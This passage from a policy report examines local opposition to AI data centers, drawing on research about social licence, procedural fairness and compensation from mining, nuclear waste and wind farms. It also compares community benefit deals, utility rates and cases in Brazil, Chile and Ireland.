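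Congress probably has the power to do more. A September report by the Congressional Research Service, as summarized by the news service Legis1, found that Congress could regulate where data centers are built under its power over interstate commerce, though no court has ruled on this. Congress could not order state officials to carry out its policy, so if it voided a county's ban, it might also need to create a federal permit, like the one that lets federal regulators approve interstate gas pipelines. The law firm Bracewell (2026) cites pipelines and long-distance power lines as precedents.

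A milder model is the 1996 Telecommunications Act, which Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) mentions. The act leaves cell tower zoning to local boards but requires them to decide within a reasonable time, give written reasons and disregard radio emissions that meet federal limits.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, doubts that states will help the industry by preempting local limits on data centers, because governors now compete to look tough on them. It sees more support for preemption in Washington, where President Trump wrote in August that communities refusing data centers would end up "backwards and poor". Federal preemption would still need votes from members of Congress whose constituents are fighting projects, and Bresnahan's bill suggests that some Republicans would resist.

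### What mining research found about fairness

Mining companies have long known that a project with legal permits can still face local opposition. Since the late 1990s, they have used the term "social licence" for the continuing acceptance of a project by the people around it.

Kieren Moffat and Airong Zhang tested how that acceptance forms in *The Paths to Social Licence to Operate* (2014). They surveyed people living in an Australian mining region and used path analysis, a statistical method that estimates a chain of associations at once. The chain ran in two steps:

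contact with the company, fair treatment, effects on local services → trust in the company → acceptance of the mine

Residents who felt fairly treated, meaning that the company listened to them and gave them a say, trusted it more. So did those who described their contact with its staff as pleasant, and the quality of contact mattered more than the amount. People who thought mining had strained local services, such as housing and health care, trusted the company less. Greater trust was associated with greater acceptance.

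These are links between opinions, so cause could also run the other way, since someone who already likes the mine may remember its meetings as fair. The model also didn't measure jobs or money, so it can't show whether fairness matters as much as benefit. In a later national survey, *A Balancing Act* (2015), Zhang and Moffat did ask about benefits. Australians accepted mining more when they thought its benefits outweighed its harms and when they had confidence in how government regulated it.

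Research on American wind farms comes closer to the data center case, because turbines also bring few permanent jobs. *Reconsidering Barriers to Wind Power Projects* (Firestone et al., 2018) drew on 1,705 responses from people living within about five miles of a wind project and focused on those who had lived there before construction. People who thought the developer had been open were more likely to call the planning process fair. Openness and a chance to influence the outcome were also associated with a better opinion of the turbines. The survey took place after the turbines were up, so it relied on memory, as the mining study did, and it left out places where opponents had stopped the project.

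John Owen and Deanna Kemp object to the concept of a social licence in *Social Licence and Mining* (2013). They argue that the mining industry adopted it in response to opposition and has used it to seek only as much acceptance as a mine needs to keep running. Nobody issues a social licence, it has no written terms, and a community has no procedure for withdrawing it. A company can therefore claim to have one whenever protests stop, even if people have only given up. The criticism applies more strongly to data centers planned under a code name.

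### Free, prior and informed consent

International law on Indigenous peoples has a stricter standard called free, prior and informed consent. It means that people agree without pressure, before the project starts, with the relevant facts, and through representatives they have chosen. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) calls on governments to seek this consent before approving projects that affect Indigenous lands.

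The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples isn't binding in itself. The International Labour Organization's Convention 169 binds the 24 or so countries that have ratified it, and the United States is not among them. For most projects, the convention requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples in good faith and seek their agreement, but it doesn't give them a veto. The Philippines goes further, with a 1997 law that makes consent a condition for projects on ancestral land. In the United States, a tribe has to agree before a company can lease its trust land, so it can refuse a data center there. If the site is just outside the reservation, federal agencies may have to consult the tribe, but they don't need its consent.

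Other American towns have no such right, and the argument for it would be hard to extend to them. Indigenous peoples base the claim on self-government and on land ownership that predates the state. A county gets its powers from the state, which can take them back, as West Virginia did.

A county could still voluntarily adopt the same standard of free, prior and informed consent, and each word would change current practice. "Informed" would rule out nondisclosure agreements on the company's name, the campus's power and water use, and the tax terms. "Prior" would put the vote before the rezoning and the first cleared trees, which would have changed the order of events in Clarksville and Harwood. "Free" would mean that the developer couldn't threaten a lawsuit over a refusal or press for a decision by the end of the month. "Consent" would require some body with the power to make a binding refusal.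 The standard wouldn't settle who counts as the community.

### Does process matter as much as benefit?

Psychologists have good evidence that procedure affects how people take bad news. Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 samples in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (1996) and found that fair procedure made the most difference when the outcome was unfavorable, as it often is for neighbors of a data center.

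The events in Peculiar, Missouri, fit this finding. Opponents there worried about water, noise, light and traffic, but according to City of Linn Valley their deeper grievance was that city staff had misrepresented what a data center is. The mayor called critics "ill-informed". The board eventually removed data centers from its zoning ordinance, which ended a $1.5 billion project. Days before voters in Festus voted out the incumbents, a records request showed that officials had privately called opponents "uneducated". But opponents had already filled the gym before anyone read those messages, so the insult can only have added to existing anger.

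Other towns don't fit the pattern of a fair process winning support and a poor one losing it. Harwood's residents had little notice of their data center, yet they voted down stricter reviews of later projects. Monterey Park's council put a ban to an open public vote, and 86 percent of voters approved it.

Opposition that exists before there is a project, as in Boise, can't be a reaction to how officials handled the project. Local officials told the Federation of American Scientists that complaints used to be about particular problems, such as noise or a site too close to homes, but had broadened over the past six to twelve months into opposition to any data center. Some interviewees deal with angry residents for a living, and one called the national movement "largely misinformed or uninformed", so their account may be unsympathetic, but the change they describe matches the polls.

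Some people argue that residents complain about process as a pretext for blocking projects they dislike. There is evidence that people who feel strongly judge procedures by their results. Linda Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen (2002), in *Understanding Judgments of Fairness in a Real-World Political Context*, followed American opinion on Elián González, a Cuban boy whose relatives in Miami fought to keep him from returning to his father. People with strong moral convictions about where he belonged called the process fair or unfair mainly according to whether it gave the result they wanted. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may judge a zoning hearing the same way.

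Lawsuits over procedure can't show how many opponents care about the process itself. Neighbors can sue over a defective public notice but seldom over a bad deal, so people who sincerely object to the process and people who use the objection as a tactic file the same suit. A better test is whether people accept the same decision after officials repeat the process properly, but nobody seems to have measured this for data centers. Opponents' motives also don't affect whether their complaint is true. Prince William County's board broke the notice law, whatever its opponents wanted.

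The claim that process matters as much as benefit goes beyond the evidence. Residents' main objections are to water, power and noise, and a developer's openness reduces none of these. Process seems to have more effect on how hard the losing side fights and on whether an approval survives the next election or a court challenge. A survey experiment could compare the effects of process and benefit directly by varying the developer's openness and the size of the tax payments.

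## Can payments or guarantees win consent?

Economists would respond to local opposition with compensation. If a campus is worth more to its owner than it costs the neighbors, some payment would leave both sides better off. The hypothetical company described earlier would lose $40 million by using its next-best site. Suppose that noise, traffic and other harms would cost the town's 2,000 households $9.8 million in total. If the company paid every household $10,000, it would spend $20 million and still be $20 million better off than at the other site, and the average household would have a net gain of $5,100.

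As in the shale counties, the average can mislead. If 100 households beside the campus lose $60,000 each and the other 1,900 lose $2,000 each, the same checks leave 1,900 households better off and 100 households $50,000 worse off. The project would easily win a referendum even if all 100 households beside it voted no. Paying each household what it loses would solve this, but only the household knows that amount, and it has a reason to exaggerate.

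In 1977 the policy scholar Michael O'Hare proposed an auction in which towns would name the payment they required to host an unwanted facility. Massachusetts tried a related idea in a 1980 law that made developers of hazardous waste plants negotiate compensation with the host town, but nobody ever built a plant under the law.

### The Swiss village that turned down money

The best-known evidence against paying comes from Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village of about 2,100 people and a candidate site for storing low- and medium-level radioactive waste. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 residents whether they would accept the waste, and 50.8 percent said yes. When the same people were offered a yearly payment for each resident, acceptance fell to 24.6 percent. In a second survey, of 206 people, it fell from 41.0 to 27.4 percent, according to Solving for Pattern's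 *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog summary of the research. The size of the offer, which went as high as $8,700 a person, made no difference.

In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), Frey and Oberholzer-Gee call this motivation crowding-out, meaning that payment weakens people's other reasons for doing something. Once money was offered, a villager who could have agreed out of civic duty, because the waste had to go somewhere, would instead be selling the village's safety. Bolle, an economist, cites a similar effect at Israeli kindergartens, where parents collected their children even later after the staff introduced a fine for lateness.

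Two other explanations of the Swiss result seem unlikely. When Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked, only about 6 percent of respondents connected the size of the payment with the size of the risk, so few seem to have taken a large payment as a sign of danger. Almost nobody who had refused changed their answer when the offer went up, which suggests that residents weren't holding out for more. It is harder to rule out that people refused because the money was hypothetical. They gave up nothing by refusing, and refusing looks honorable in front of an interviewer.

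The village's later behavior supports that reading. Under an agreement described in Année Politique Suisse's *Autorisation d'un dépôt pour déchets faiblement et moyennement radioactifs*, Wolfenschiessen would get 3.5 million Swiss francs a year for 40 years, or about 1,700 francs per resident each year. The canton's electricity company would get free power worth about the same. Residents approved the agreement in 1994. *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg* reports that 63 percent voted to host the company that would build and run the site. So the paid deal won more support in the vote than the unpaid one had in the survey. The payments may have felt less like a bribe because they went to the village budget, whereas the survey had offered money to individuals. Opinion may also have shifted in the meantime.

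Swiss law gave the final say to the whole canton of Nidwalden, and 52.5 percent of its voters said no in June 1995. In September 2002, 57.5 percent rejected a smaller test tunnel, although the village, which stood to gain financially, was still in favor, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Payments had won over the village but not the canton, and a data center developer could make the same mistake by paying one town when a whole county votes.

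Swiss nuclear waste companies still pay host regions. swissnuclear's *Settlements and compensation* describes the payments as voluntary and as recognition for contributing to "a task for society as a whole", the kind of description one would use to keep payments from crowding out civic motives.

### Payments for wind farms

Wind farms are a closer comparison for data centers than nuclear waste sites are, because the main complaints are about noise and scenery. The evidence on compensation is more favorable for wind farms, though results vary across studies.

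*Green vs. Green* (Groothuis, Groothuis and Whitehead, 2008) estimated that households in the North Carolina mountains would accept turbines in their view for about $23 a year per household. People who saw wind as clean energy would accept less. In Ireland, Brennan and Van Rensburg (2016) asked people to choose between hypothetical wind projects. Most would accept the drawbacks in exchange for money, and they asked for less if the community had its own representative in the process.

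*Community Benefits or Community Bribes?* (Walker, Russel and Kurz, 2017) tested the bribery problem with an experiment inside a British postal survey. Some residents read that government policy required the developer to provide community benefits, and others read that the developer had chosen to offer them. Support for the wind farm was higher in the first group, partly because fewer people saw the money as a bribe. Danish law, however, has required several kinds of compensation for wind farm neighbors, and *Distributive Fairness and Local Acceptance of Wind Turbines* (Jørgensen, Anker and Lassen, 2020) found that they did little for local acceptance and that some residents still saw them as bribery.

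The simplest explanation for the difference between the wind and nuclear results is that payment works best when people already think the project is fairly harmless. Many people like wind power and object only to having it nearby, so money can offset that objection. Money is less likely to persuade someone who thinks a facility will poison the water.

It is unclear whether payments could win over opponents of data centers. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* reports a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans about four kinds of facility. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed it, concluded that people judge data centers as they judge other big industrial projects, "as a mix of benefits and burdens." That would leave room for compensation. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute,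 reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In a randomized experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills, its researchers found that people judged the other facilities on their merits but judged data centers by their view of the AI industry. If so, a payment for noise won't address the main objection. Both conclusions could have been right when they were reached, since opinion has shifted. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports that about 40 percent of people in the November poll supported a local data center and 32 percent opposed one. By June, about 65 percent were opposed.

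### What people say their support would cost

The June survey by the University of Virginia also asked the 2,642 people who didn't support a local data center how large a tax rebate would make them "willing to say" they supported the project. The question described a company negotiating a one-time rebate for all local residents. The median answer was $10,000, and about 22 percent said it would take more than $1 million. Richer people wanted more. The median was $25,000 for people with household incomes between $75,000 and $150,000, and $50,000 for those with higher incomes.

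Paying $10,000 to each resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. That is more than the $144 million in full property tax that the example $1 billion campus would pay over 20 years, but less than 1 percent of the cost of the $43 billion Stargate campus in Saline Township, Michigan. Payments this large would be unaffordable for an ordinary data center but a minor expense for the largest AI sites.

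A developer who only needs to win a vote could pay somewhat less than the $10,000 median. About 18 percent of respondents already supported a data center, so a majority requires another 32 percent, or roughly two in five of the non-supporters. Half of the non-supporters would take $10,000 or less, which would bring total support to about 59 percent. The 22 percent would presumably still fight the project.

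These prices deserve only modest trust. Respondents lost nothing by naming a high figure, and the question described a negotiation, which invites people to open high. Some answers above $1 million are probably refusals. Other answers may be too low, because a respondent who imagines a quiet building would want more after hearing the real one. Telling a pollster that one supports a project is also a weaker commitment than voting for it. The rise in prices with income does support the data, since $10,000 matters less to a rich household and random answers wouldn't produce that pattern.

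Developers have begun making offers of about this size. NorthPoint Development has proposed paying $10,000 to every household in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, if it is allowed to build a campus for Amazon. Slashdot's *Data Center Developer Offers $10,000 Checks To Nearby Households* (2026) reports a 1,300-acre site and 4,500 households, so the offer would cost $45 million. Some residents have called it a bribe. In De Soto, Kansas, Digital Realty has offered each household $1,000 a year in utility and property tax credits for ten years, according to CBS News' *Data center developer offers residents of Kansas town $1,000 each* (2026). At 5 percent interest, those credits are worth about $7,700 today, and a renter whose landlord pays both bills might not benefit. Both offers are per household, while the University of Virginia's county total assumes a payment to every resident, so a family of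 four would get four payments instead of one.

Compensating host communities has support in both parties. Collins (2026) reports in *Trump says data centers should pay locals to get them on side* that President Trump wants developers to pay locals. Hoplamazian (2026) reports in *Want an Animal Shelter?* that Maryland's Democratic administration has told counties to write "wish lists" for developers.

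### What the contracts promise

Checks to residents are still rare, and most of the money in existing deals goes to local governments. The terms differ most in who can enforce them and what survives if the company leaves.

| Instrument | Who receives the benefit | Who can enforce it | If the site closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community benefits agreement | City, county or named funds | The local government that signed | Later installments may stop, unless a bank guarantee or lien secures them |
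| Revenue share set by law | Public treasury | Tax authorities | New revenue stops |
| Payment or dividend to residents | Households | Whoever signed the contract, or the state if a law creates it | Installments stop, unless an invested fund pays them |
| Electricity rate for large users | Other customers, through their bills | State utility regulator | Minimum payments or exit fees, if the rate includes them |
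| Water and road funding | Utility or public works department | The local government that signed | The town keeps the works and the upkeep |
| Company pledge | Whoever the company names | Usually nobody outside the company | Nothing further is owed |

A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises money, jobs or protections to a locality. Of the ten agreements that the Federation of American Scientists compared, only the one in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, is called a community benefits agreement. Its developers must give $10 million to a community foundation and $10 million to a clean energy fund, and a letter of credit backs the payments, so a bank has to pay if the developers don't. The agreement also caps water use at 20,000 gallons a day. The city can ask for noise tests only once every two years, and the agreement sets no decibel limit.

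Many of the other agreements combine payments with much larger tax breaks. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, will receive $18 million for a community fund over the life of its project and will rebate an estimated $529 million in property tax over 20 years, or about $29 for every dollar the fund receives. If the company would have come without the rebate, the fund returns only a small part of the tax the city would have collected.

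The $6 billion project in Festus, Missouri, is similar. The developers agreed to pay the city $40 million over ten years, plus $5 million for a fire station, but only if they receive an abatement that removes all tax on equipment for five years and most of it for another 20. On the assumptions of the earlier worked example, the tax forgone in the first five years is $126 million, while the payments total $15 million, or $20 million with the fire station. Festus did get one term that addresses unequal losses, a buyout program through which owners of certain homes within 1,000 feet can sell.

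In Frederick County, Maryland, the developer will contribute more than $110 million to schools, parks, a fire engine and other projects, and in return the county will freeze its zoning rules during construction. The agreement limits noise at the property line to 55 decibels, where the zoning would have allowed 70. The developer also has to publicly support a future state law taxing data center equipment. A transfer to a new owner requires the county's approval, which several other agreements don't require.

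The money can go to unexpected recipients. In Warrenton, Missouri, the developer will pay the county sheriff's department $45 million over 15 years and the school district $100,000. The school district will also get payments that replace equipment tax, set at a quarter of the normal amount, while the fire and ambulance districts can get the full amount.

Enforcement falls to the local government in each case, so residents depend on officials to sue a company that may by then supply a large part of the budget. The remedies are often narrow. The agreement with Pima County, Arizona, lets the developer decide how to spend the projected contributions and bars the county from seeking a court order to make the company meet its obligations. El Paso, Texas, can reduce its tax rebate if the developer falls short of 50 jobs, and the developer in Warrenton owes extra payments if it doesn't create 70.

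Few agreements plan for closure in detail. The buildings of a data center in Marysville, Ohio, are exempt from property tax for 15 years. If the data center stops operating for more than a year, the city can recover up to 100 percent of the exempted tax for that year and the two before it, secured by a lien on the property. A company that left at the end of the exemption would therefore repay the tax for at most three of the 15 years. St. Louis requires a decommissioning plan if a data center site stands vacant for more than a year. It's unclear how well such terms work, since several people the federation interviewed couldn't name a data center that had shut down.

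Outright gifts avoid this problem, because a town that already has the money doesn't need a clawback. OpenAI, Oracle and other companies gave $10 million for a recreation center in Saline, and Compass Datacenters gave $15 million for an animal shelter in Ellis County, Texas, according to Hoplamazian. But the Saline gift is about 0.02 percent of what the nearby campus costs.

### Revenue shares and dividends

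A law that sets the same payment for every project would reduce haggling. Polimetrics favors this over separate agreements because well-organized local groups can use one-off negotiations to extract money for themselves, as critics say has happened in California. People may also be less likely to see a required payment as a bribe, as the British wind experiment found. However, a state that set a high share might lose projects to its neighbors, and people could still fight over how to divide the revenue, as they did in Peru's mining regions.

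Electricity charges like those in De Soto and Virginia are the closest equivalent to an oil royalty on data centers. A permanent fund like Alaska's could make such payments outlast the industry, because Alaska's dividend would continue if drilling stopped. Each Alaskan resident got $1,702 in 2024. Paying the same amount to everyone in a county of 24,000 would cost $41 million a year, more than five times the full tax on a $1 billion campus.

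*Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity* (Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally, 2026) proposes making residents part owners. Developers and outside investors would put some of their project shares into a "community equity endowment", and residents would decide how to spend any windfall. Residents could take their share in cash or computing time. They would gain if the site turned out to be very valuable. If the project failed, they would get nothing, and those living beside the campus would already have put up with years of construction.

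### Electricity, water and roads

Some residents may care more about avoiding a loss than receiving a payment. In a poll reported in E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?*, support for a local data center halved when the question added $10 a month, or $120 a year, to energy bills. At $25 a month, nearly half of those who had been open to a project said they would oppose it. It therefore seems to take far less money to lose a supporter through higher bills than to win over an opponent with a payment, though the loss and payment results come from different polls.

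Separate rates for large users are meant to prevent that loss. In 2025 Ohio's utility regulator approved a rate for AEP Ohio that requires large new data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A campus that reserved 500 megawatts and used 100 would pay for 425. Data centers that leave early also owe a fee. This is the strongest protection against closure of any instrument in use, because a regulator enforces it and it applies to every company that qualifies.

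But such a rate covers only the cost of serving the data center, and doesn't stop its demand from raising capacity prices across the region. An agreement to disconnect during shortages would do more, because utilities build plants to meet peak demand. The Centre for Net Zero, Octopus Energy's research arm, found that 22 percent of the public supported data centers with standard connections and 43 percent supported them if they would lose power before homes did, according to thinc.blog's *Put Data Centers to Work* (2026). That increase is one of the largest for any guarantee in a survey, but support was still below half.

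Developers' commitments to fund water and road work range from firm duties to vague intentions. Festus makes its developers pay for all water and sewer improvements. Marysville's developer only has to cooperate on traffic in a "commercially reasonable" way. El Paso's developer pays for a road, and the city then refunds up to $7.5 million. Frederick County will build a system, at the developer's expense, to supply up to 5.3 million gallons a day of treated wastewater for cooling. The developer's maximum allocation of drinking water will fall from 1.5 million to 0.3 million gallons a day. If the campus closed, the county could be left maintaining a system sized for one customer.

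### Microsoft's promise

In *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (January 2026), Microsoft promises host communities that it won't ask them to reduce its property tax and will ask utilities to charge it rates high enough to cover the cost of serving it. It also promises to return more water than it uses and to publish its water use by region. Microsoft had previously accepted tax abatements in Ohio and Iowa, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Pledges Full Power Costs, No Tax Breaks*.

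Microsoft's property tax promise is valuable because it removes the cost that made several of the contracts above poor bargains. But it applies to data centers that Microsoft builds, owns and operates, so it may not cover those the company leases from others. It also doesn't mention state sales tax exemptions, and it doesn't strictly rule out accepting an abatement that Microsoft didn't ask for.

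Bloomberg's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won’t Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the company would achieve its goals. The environmental group Stand.earth (2026) called the plan a "just trust us" sales pitch. Microsoft repeated the tax promise in a May handout for residents, but a handout isn't a contract, so a town would have little basis to sue if the company changed its mind. A county that wants to rely on the pledge can ask Microsoft to put the same words in a development agreement. In a poll by the Rainey Center, a policy group, 61 percent of voters wanted Congress to make a voluntary industry pledge legally binding, and only 15 percent thought the voluntary version was enough.

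### Has any of this changed a vote?

Nobody seems to have measured whether a benefits agreement, a resident payment, a special electricity rate or a company pledge has made a real community more likely to approve a data center. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) notes that research on public opinion about data centers is still limited. In the Rainey Center poll, two-thirds of voters said they would require a benefits agreement before construction begins, but someone who wants such a rule may still vote against the project it covers.

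Results vary among individual cases. Festus negotiated $45 million in payments, but residents still voted out the incumbents. The developers of Project Tango in Florida offered to hide their building behind pines and palms, but the project failed. Clarksville, Arkansas, approved financing for a campus that will make payments in place of property tax, though construction had already begun.

Comparing towns that got payment offers with towns that didn't would be misleading, because developers have the most reason to offer money where opposition is strongest. Payments could appear to cause refusals that would have happened anyway. A fairer test would compare similar towns that received different offers for reasons unrelated to local opinion, such as a state law that requires payments only from campuses above a certain size.

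## Does the same pattern appear outside the United States?

Singer's enclave argument concerned foreign companies that build in poorer countries and send the profits home. Data centers abroad are a closer test of it than those in the United States, where the largest cloud companies and the firms that design their chips are based. Data centers abroad also help separate the effects of foreign ownership from the effects of hosting a lot of capital and few workers.

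### A flooded town in southern Brazil

In September 2024 Scala Data Centers announced "AI City", a campus in Eldorado do Sul, a town near Porto Alegre in Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil. Floods earlier that year had destroyed 81 percent of the town's houses and businesses, according to The Wire's *Mirage or Real Jobs?* (2026). Sirlei Souza, a community leader in a village 2.5 miles from the site, said people were "very happy" about the news because many of them had to leave the region to find work.

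Scala said the campus could eventually attract $50 billion. BNamericas' *Scala unveils plans to create US$50bn datacenter complex in Brazil's south* reports that the company was committing only to a 54-megawatt first phase of 3 billion reais ($544 million), about 1 percent of that amount. According to Brasil de Fato, the state government's upper figure was 500 billion reais, about 20 times the largest private investment in the state's history.

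The Assembleia Legislativa do Rio Grande do Sul's *Relatório Final da Subcomissão dos Data Centers* (2026) examines the agreement between Scala and the state. The legislative subcommittee found only two fairly concrete promises by the company. Scala promised about 3,000 direct and indirect jobs, without specifying their pay or duration. It also promised to keep operating in the state for 15 years, but that period began at signing, so it ends in September 2039 no matter when the first building opens. The investment clause covers "up to" 3 billion reais, which the subcommittee summarized as anything from zero to 3 billion. In return, the state agreed to seek exemptions from its sales tax on equipment and to process environmental licenses as quickly as possible.

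The subcommittee heard that a 20-megawatt module needs about 22 data center employees, 60 to 80 people for cleaning and maintenance, and 22 of the customers' own computer staff. At that rate, the 54-megawatt first phase would employ roughly 280 to 335 people, about a tenth of the promised 3,000. The rest would have to be builders or workers elsewhere.

By February 2026 Scala had about 700 hectares of land, the signed agreement and federal approval to draw up to 1,800 megawatts from the grid. It had not started environmental licensing, although the agreement gave 2026 as the expected opening year for the campus.

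The approved load is about 40 percent more than the average demand of all the state's households. Brazilian utilities spread the cost of grid reinforcements across their customers, so households would normally risk paying part of it. Eldorado is unusual because a nearby substation has spare capacity, which Scala says dates from plans for a car complex that nobody built. But the local power distributor told the subcommittee that a campus this large would very probably need a bigger distribution network, and other customers could pay part of the cost.

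Residents had little say in the project. Data Center Dynamics reported that the town passed a law for it in December 2024, three months after the announcement. The law extended the urban zone to include the site and provides for "simplified and self-declaratory" licensing. The Mbya-Guarani, Indigenous neighbors living in roadside camps after the flood destroyed their village, did not know about the project, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Eldorado do Sul opens its doors to a multi-billion dollar data center*. Brazil's National Human Rights Council (CNDH) did not send its mission to the area until March 2026, according to its *Relatório da Missão da Relatoria de Inteligência Artificial* (2026).

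Much of the secrecy came from governments. The state's development department never answered the subcommittee's request for the studies behind the investment estimates, and the town halls of Eldorado do Sul and neighboring Charqueadas didn't reply to its requests for meetings. Scala showed the subcommittee the site and answered its questions. Even with full information, a town that has just lost most of its houses is in a poor position to refuse an investor.

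### The forecast of 12,560 jobs

*Brasil como Hub de Infraestrutura Digital* (2026), by the Getulio Vargas Foundation's consulting arm, FGV Projetos, predicts the jobs a 100-megawatt AI data center would create in Brazil. It forecasts 12,560 direct and indirect jobs during 18 to 36 months of construction and installation, and about 1,860 permanent jobs after that. The data center company Scala and the gas company Norgás commissioned the study, according to Santos Filho (2026), in *Data Centers*. A Scala executive signed the foreword, which calls the study's conclusion "unequivocal".

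The data center would cost 25 billion reais, with 20 billion going to the customer's computers and 5 billion to the building and its power and cooling equipment. FGV Projetos excludes imports from its forecast and counts only the 3.6 billion, or 14 percent, that would be spent inside Brazil.

Its method for turning that spending into jobs is weaker. Brazil's input-output tables have no data center industry, so FGV Projetos used software and information services as a stand-in. More than 61 percent of the direct and indirect jobs then fall in the technology sector, which is odd for a phase that is mostly building work and electrical installation. FGV Projetos describes its main estimate as a lower limit because it leaves out workers' spending from their wages. But like other input-output estimates, it counts gross jobs, so the net gain could be smaller.

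The permanent jobs are easier to check, by multiplying the staffing of the 20-megawatt module by five.

| Permanent jobs at 100 megawatts | FGV Projetos | Module staffing × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the facility | 470 | 110 |
| Maintenance, cleaning and support | 300 | 300–400 |
| Customers' computer staff | no separate figure | 110 |
| Total connected with the site | 770 | 520–620 |
| Jobs elsewhere in the economy | 1,090 | no estimate |

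The two site totals are fairly close. Both are much higher than the 25 to 40 operators per 100 megawatts at the most automated American campuses, partly because the totals include contractors and customers' staff. Multiplying by five probably overstates the need, since larger sites use fewer people per megawatt. The figure of 770 is plausible but probably high, and the other 1,090 jobs depend entirely on the model.

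### Promises and head counts elsewhere

The Assembleia Legislativa do Rio Grande do Sul collected later worker counts from three countries. In Mexico, a Microsoft project was projected to create 70 to 100 direct jobs and 20,000 indirect ones, but two years later it had 17 employees. In Sweden, Meta announced 30,000 jobs, and a later investigation found 56. Three Amazon data centers in Spain employed about 100 people, including contractors. The Swedish comparison is probably unfair to Meta, because the 30,000 must include jobs far beyond the site. The Mexican comparison is fairer, because 17 is well below even the projected number of direct jobs.

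*Learnings from Five Cases of Data Center Development and Defiance* (Barakat, 2025) puts on-site employment at 20 jobs per data center at most. The Swedish and Spanish counts are higher, so this is too low as a general rule. Barakat works for The Maybe, a firm that wants funders to support communities resisting data centers. The five cases are all disputes, so they can't show how often projects go smoothly.

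Cases abroad show that secrecy isn't limited to American counties. In Zeewolde, in the Netherlands, Meta bought land through a company called Polar Networks, and distrust of the local government helped a new party opposed to the data center gain support. In Mexico, companies such as Microsoft have acquired water rights without their names appearing in the official records. In South Africa, the researcher Samantha Ndiwalana repeatedly asked water and electricity utilities for information and got no answer. Without that information, the South African case is evidence of secrecy but can't show who bears the cost of the power and water.

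### Water in Santiago and Ceará

Google planned a $200 million data center in Cerrillos, on the outskirts of Santiago, Chile. The dispute was about water. The original design would have cooled the servers with water from three wells, in a region with a long drought.

The judgment of the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), an environmental court in Santiago, shows that residents had little say at first. Google's local company submitted an environmental declaration, the lighter of Chile's two forms of review. Officials accepted it for review on July 19, 2019, rejected residents' August 19 request for public participation as too late, and approved the project in February 2020. Barakat lists Cerrillos among the local governments that signed nondisclosure agreements, and its mayor later regretted not warning residents about the environmental effects.

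The municipality and a group of residents went to court. In 2022 Google proposed cooling with air instead, which would end the use of groundwater, and everyone but one resident, Claudia Fuentes Lizama, withdrew from the case. In February 2024 the court found that regulators had assessed the effect on Santiago's aquifer poorly and sent the project back for a review that included climate change, according to La Tercera (2024). That September Google halted the project for a complete redesign, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google to halt data centre project in Santiago to address environmental concerns* (2024). The mayor at the time, Lorena Facuse, rejected the new version too, according to the local outlet La Batalla.

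Residents who had missed their chance to take part still changed the project, and the investment had produced no permanent jobs by then. American courts mostly check whether officials followed the rules, while the Chilean court also judged whether the water assessment was good enough. Google could do without the groundwater, but it offered to switch to air cooling only after more than a year of litigation. Air cooling usually takes more electricity, so the redesign would reduce demand on the aquifer but increase it on the grid.

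In Brazil's northeastern state of Ceará, there is a similar dispute over a 300-megawatt data center for TikTok at Pecém. Santos Filho describes the case in detail and argues that researchers should not apply American findings to Brazil without local evidence. The company says it will use less than 30 cubic meters of groundwater a day, while a technical report by federal prosecutors put the figure at 88 (about 23,000 gallons). Even the higher figure is only 0.012 liters per kilowatt-hour, a quarter of the limit in Brazil's new data center tax law. But people nearby depend mostly on wells, in a region with a history of water scarcity, and a campus that uses little water per unit of electricity can still take more than a small aquifer can supply.

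In September 2026, prosecutors and public defenders sued to keep the data center from opening until a full environmental study, tests of the wells, and free, prior and informed consultation with the Anacé, an Indigenous people, are completed. The state's environmental agency replies that an earlier study, for a hydrogen project on the same land, was enough.

### Ireland's terms for a grid connection

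Ireland is a rich country, and Dublin is one of Europe's main data center hubs. The conflict there has been over the national grid rather than one site, so there is no single promise of jobs to check. Ireland's electricity demand has grown 24 percent since 2015, according to the legal news site Mondaq, and regulators have worried that supply may not keep up.

In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the CRU, told grid operators to offer data centers connections only if doing so was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The CRU said a moratorium would not be appropriate, but the law firm William Fry describes the result as a de facto moratorium on new connections.

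New rules followed in December 2025 for data centers that draw more than 10 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 10 megawatts. Under the main conditions listed in DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026), the company must provide on-demand power generation on or near the site, and new renewable generation equal to at least 80 percent of its yearly electricity use. Grid operators must also consider whether the area is already short of electricity. The on-site plants must supply homes and businesses as well, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025).

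These conditions are expensive to meet. A 100-megawatt data center running constantly uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year, and 80 percent of that is about 700. If wind turbines average 30 percent of their maximum output, the company would need about 270 megawatts of new turbines, in addition to the plant near the site.

Ireland's rules go further toward protecting other customers than American rates for large users, such as AEP Ohio's, because they also add supply. They are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on bills, and they may create a local problem. Generation that runs on demand will often mean gas turbines, so people living near the site could breathe the exhaust from a plant that makes supply steadier for the whole country. Residents could respond to the regulator's consultation, but the decision was made nationally.

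### Does computing at home help local firms?

Santos Filho argues that the number of people working inside a data center is a poor measure of the jobs it supports. Banks, hospitals, universities and software companies rely on its computing, and many of the people who manage the systems can work from other cities. By this argument, a data center with 50 employees could support thousands of jobs that a survey of the host town would not find.

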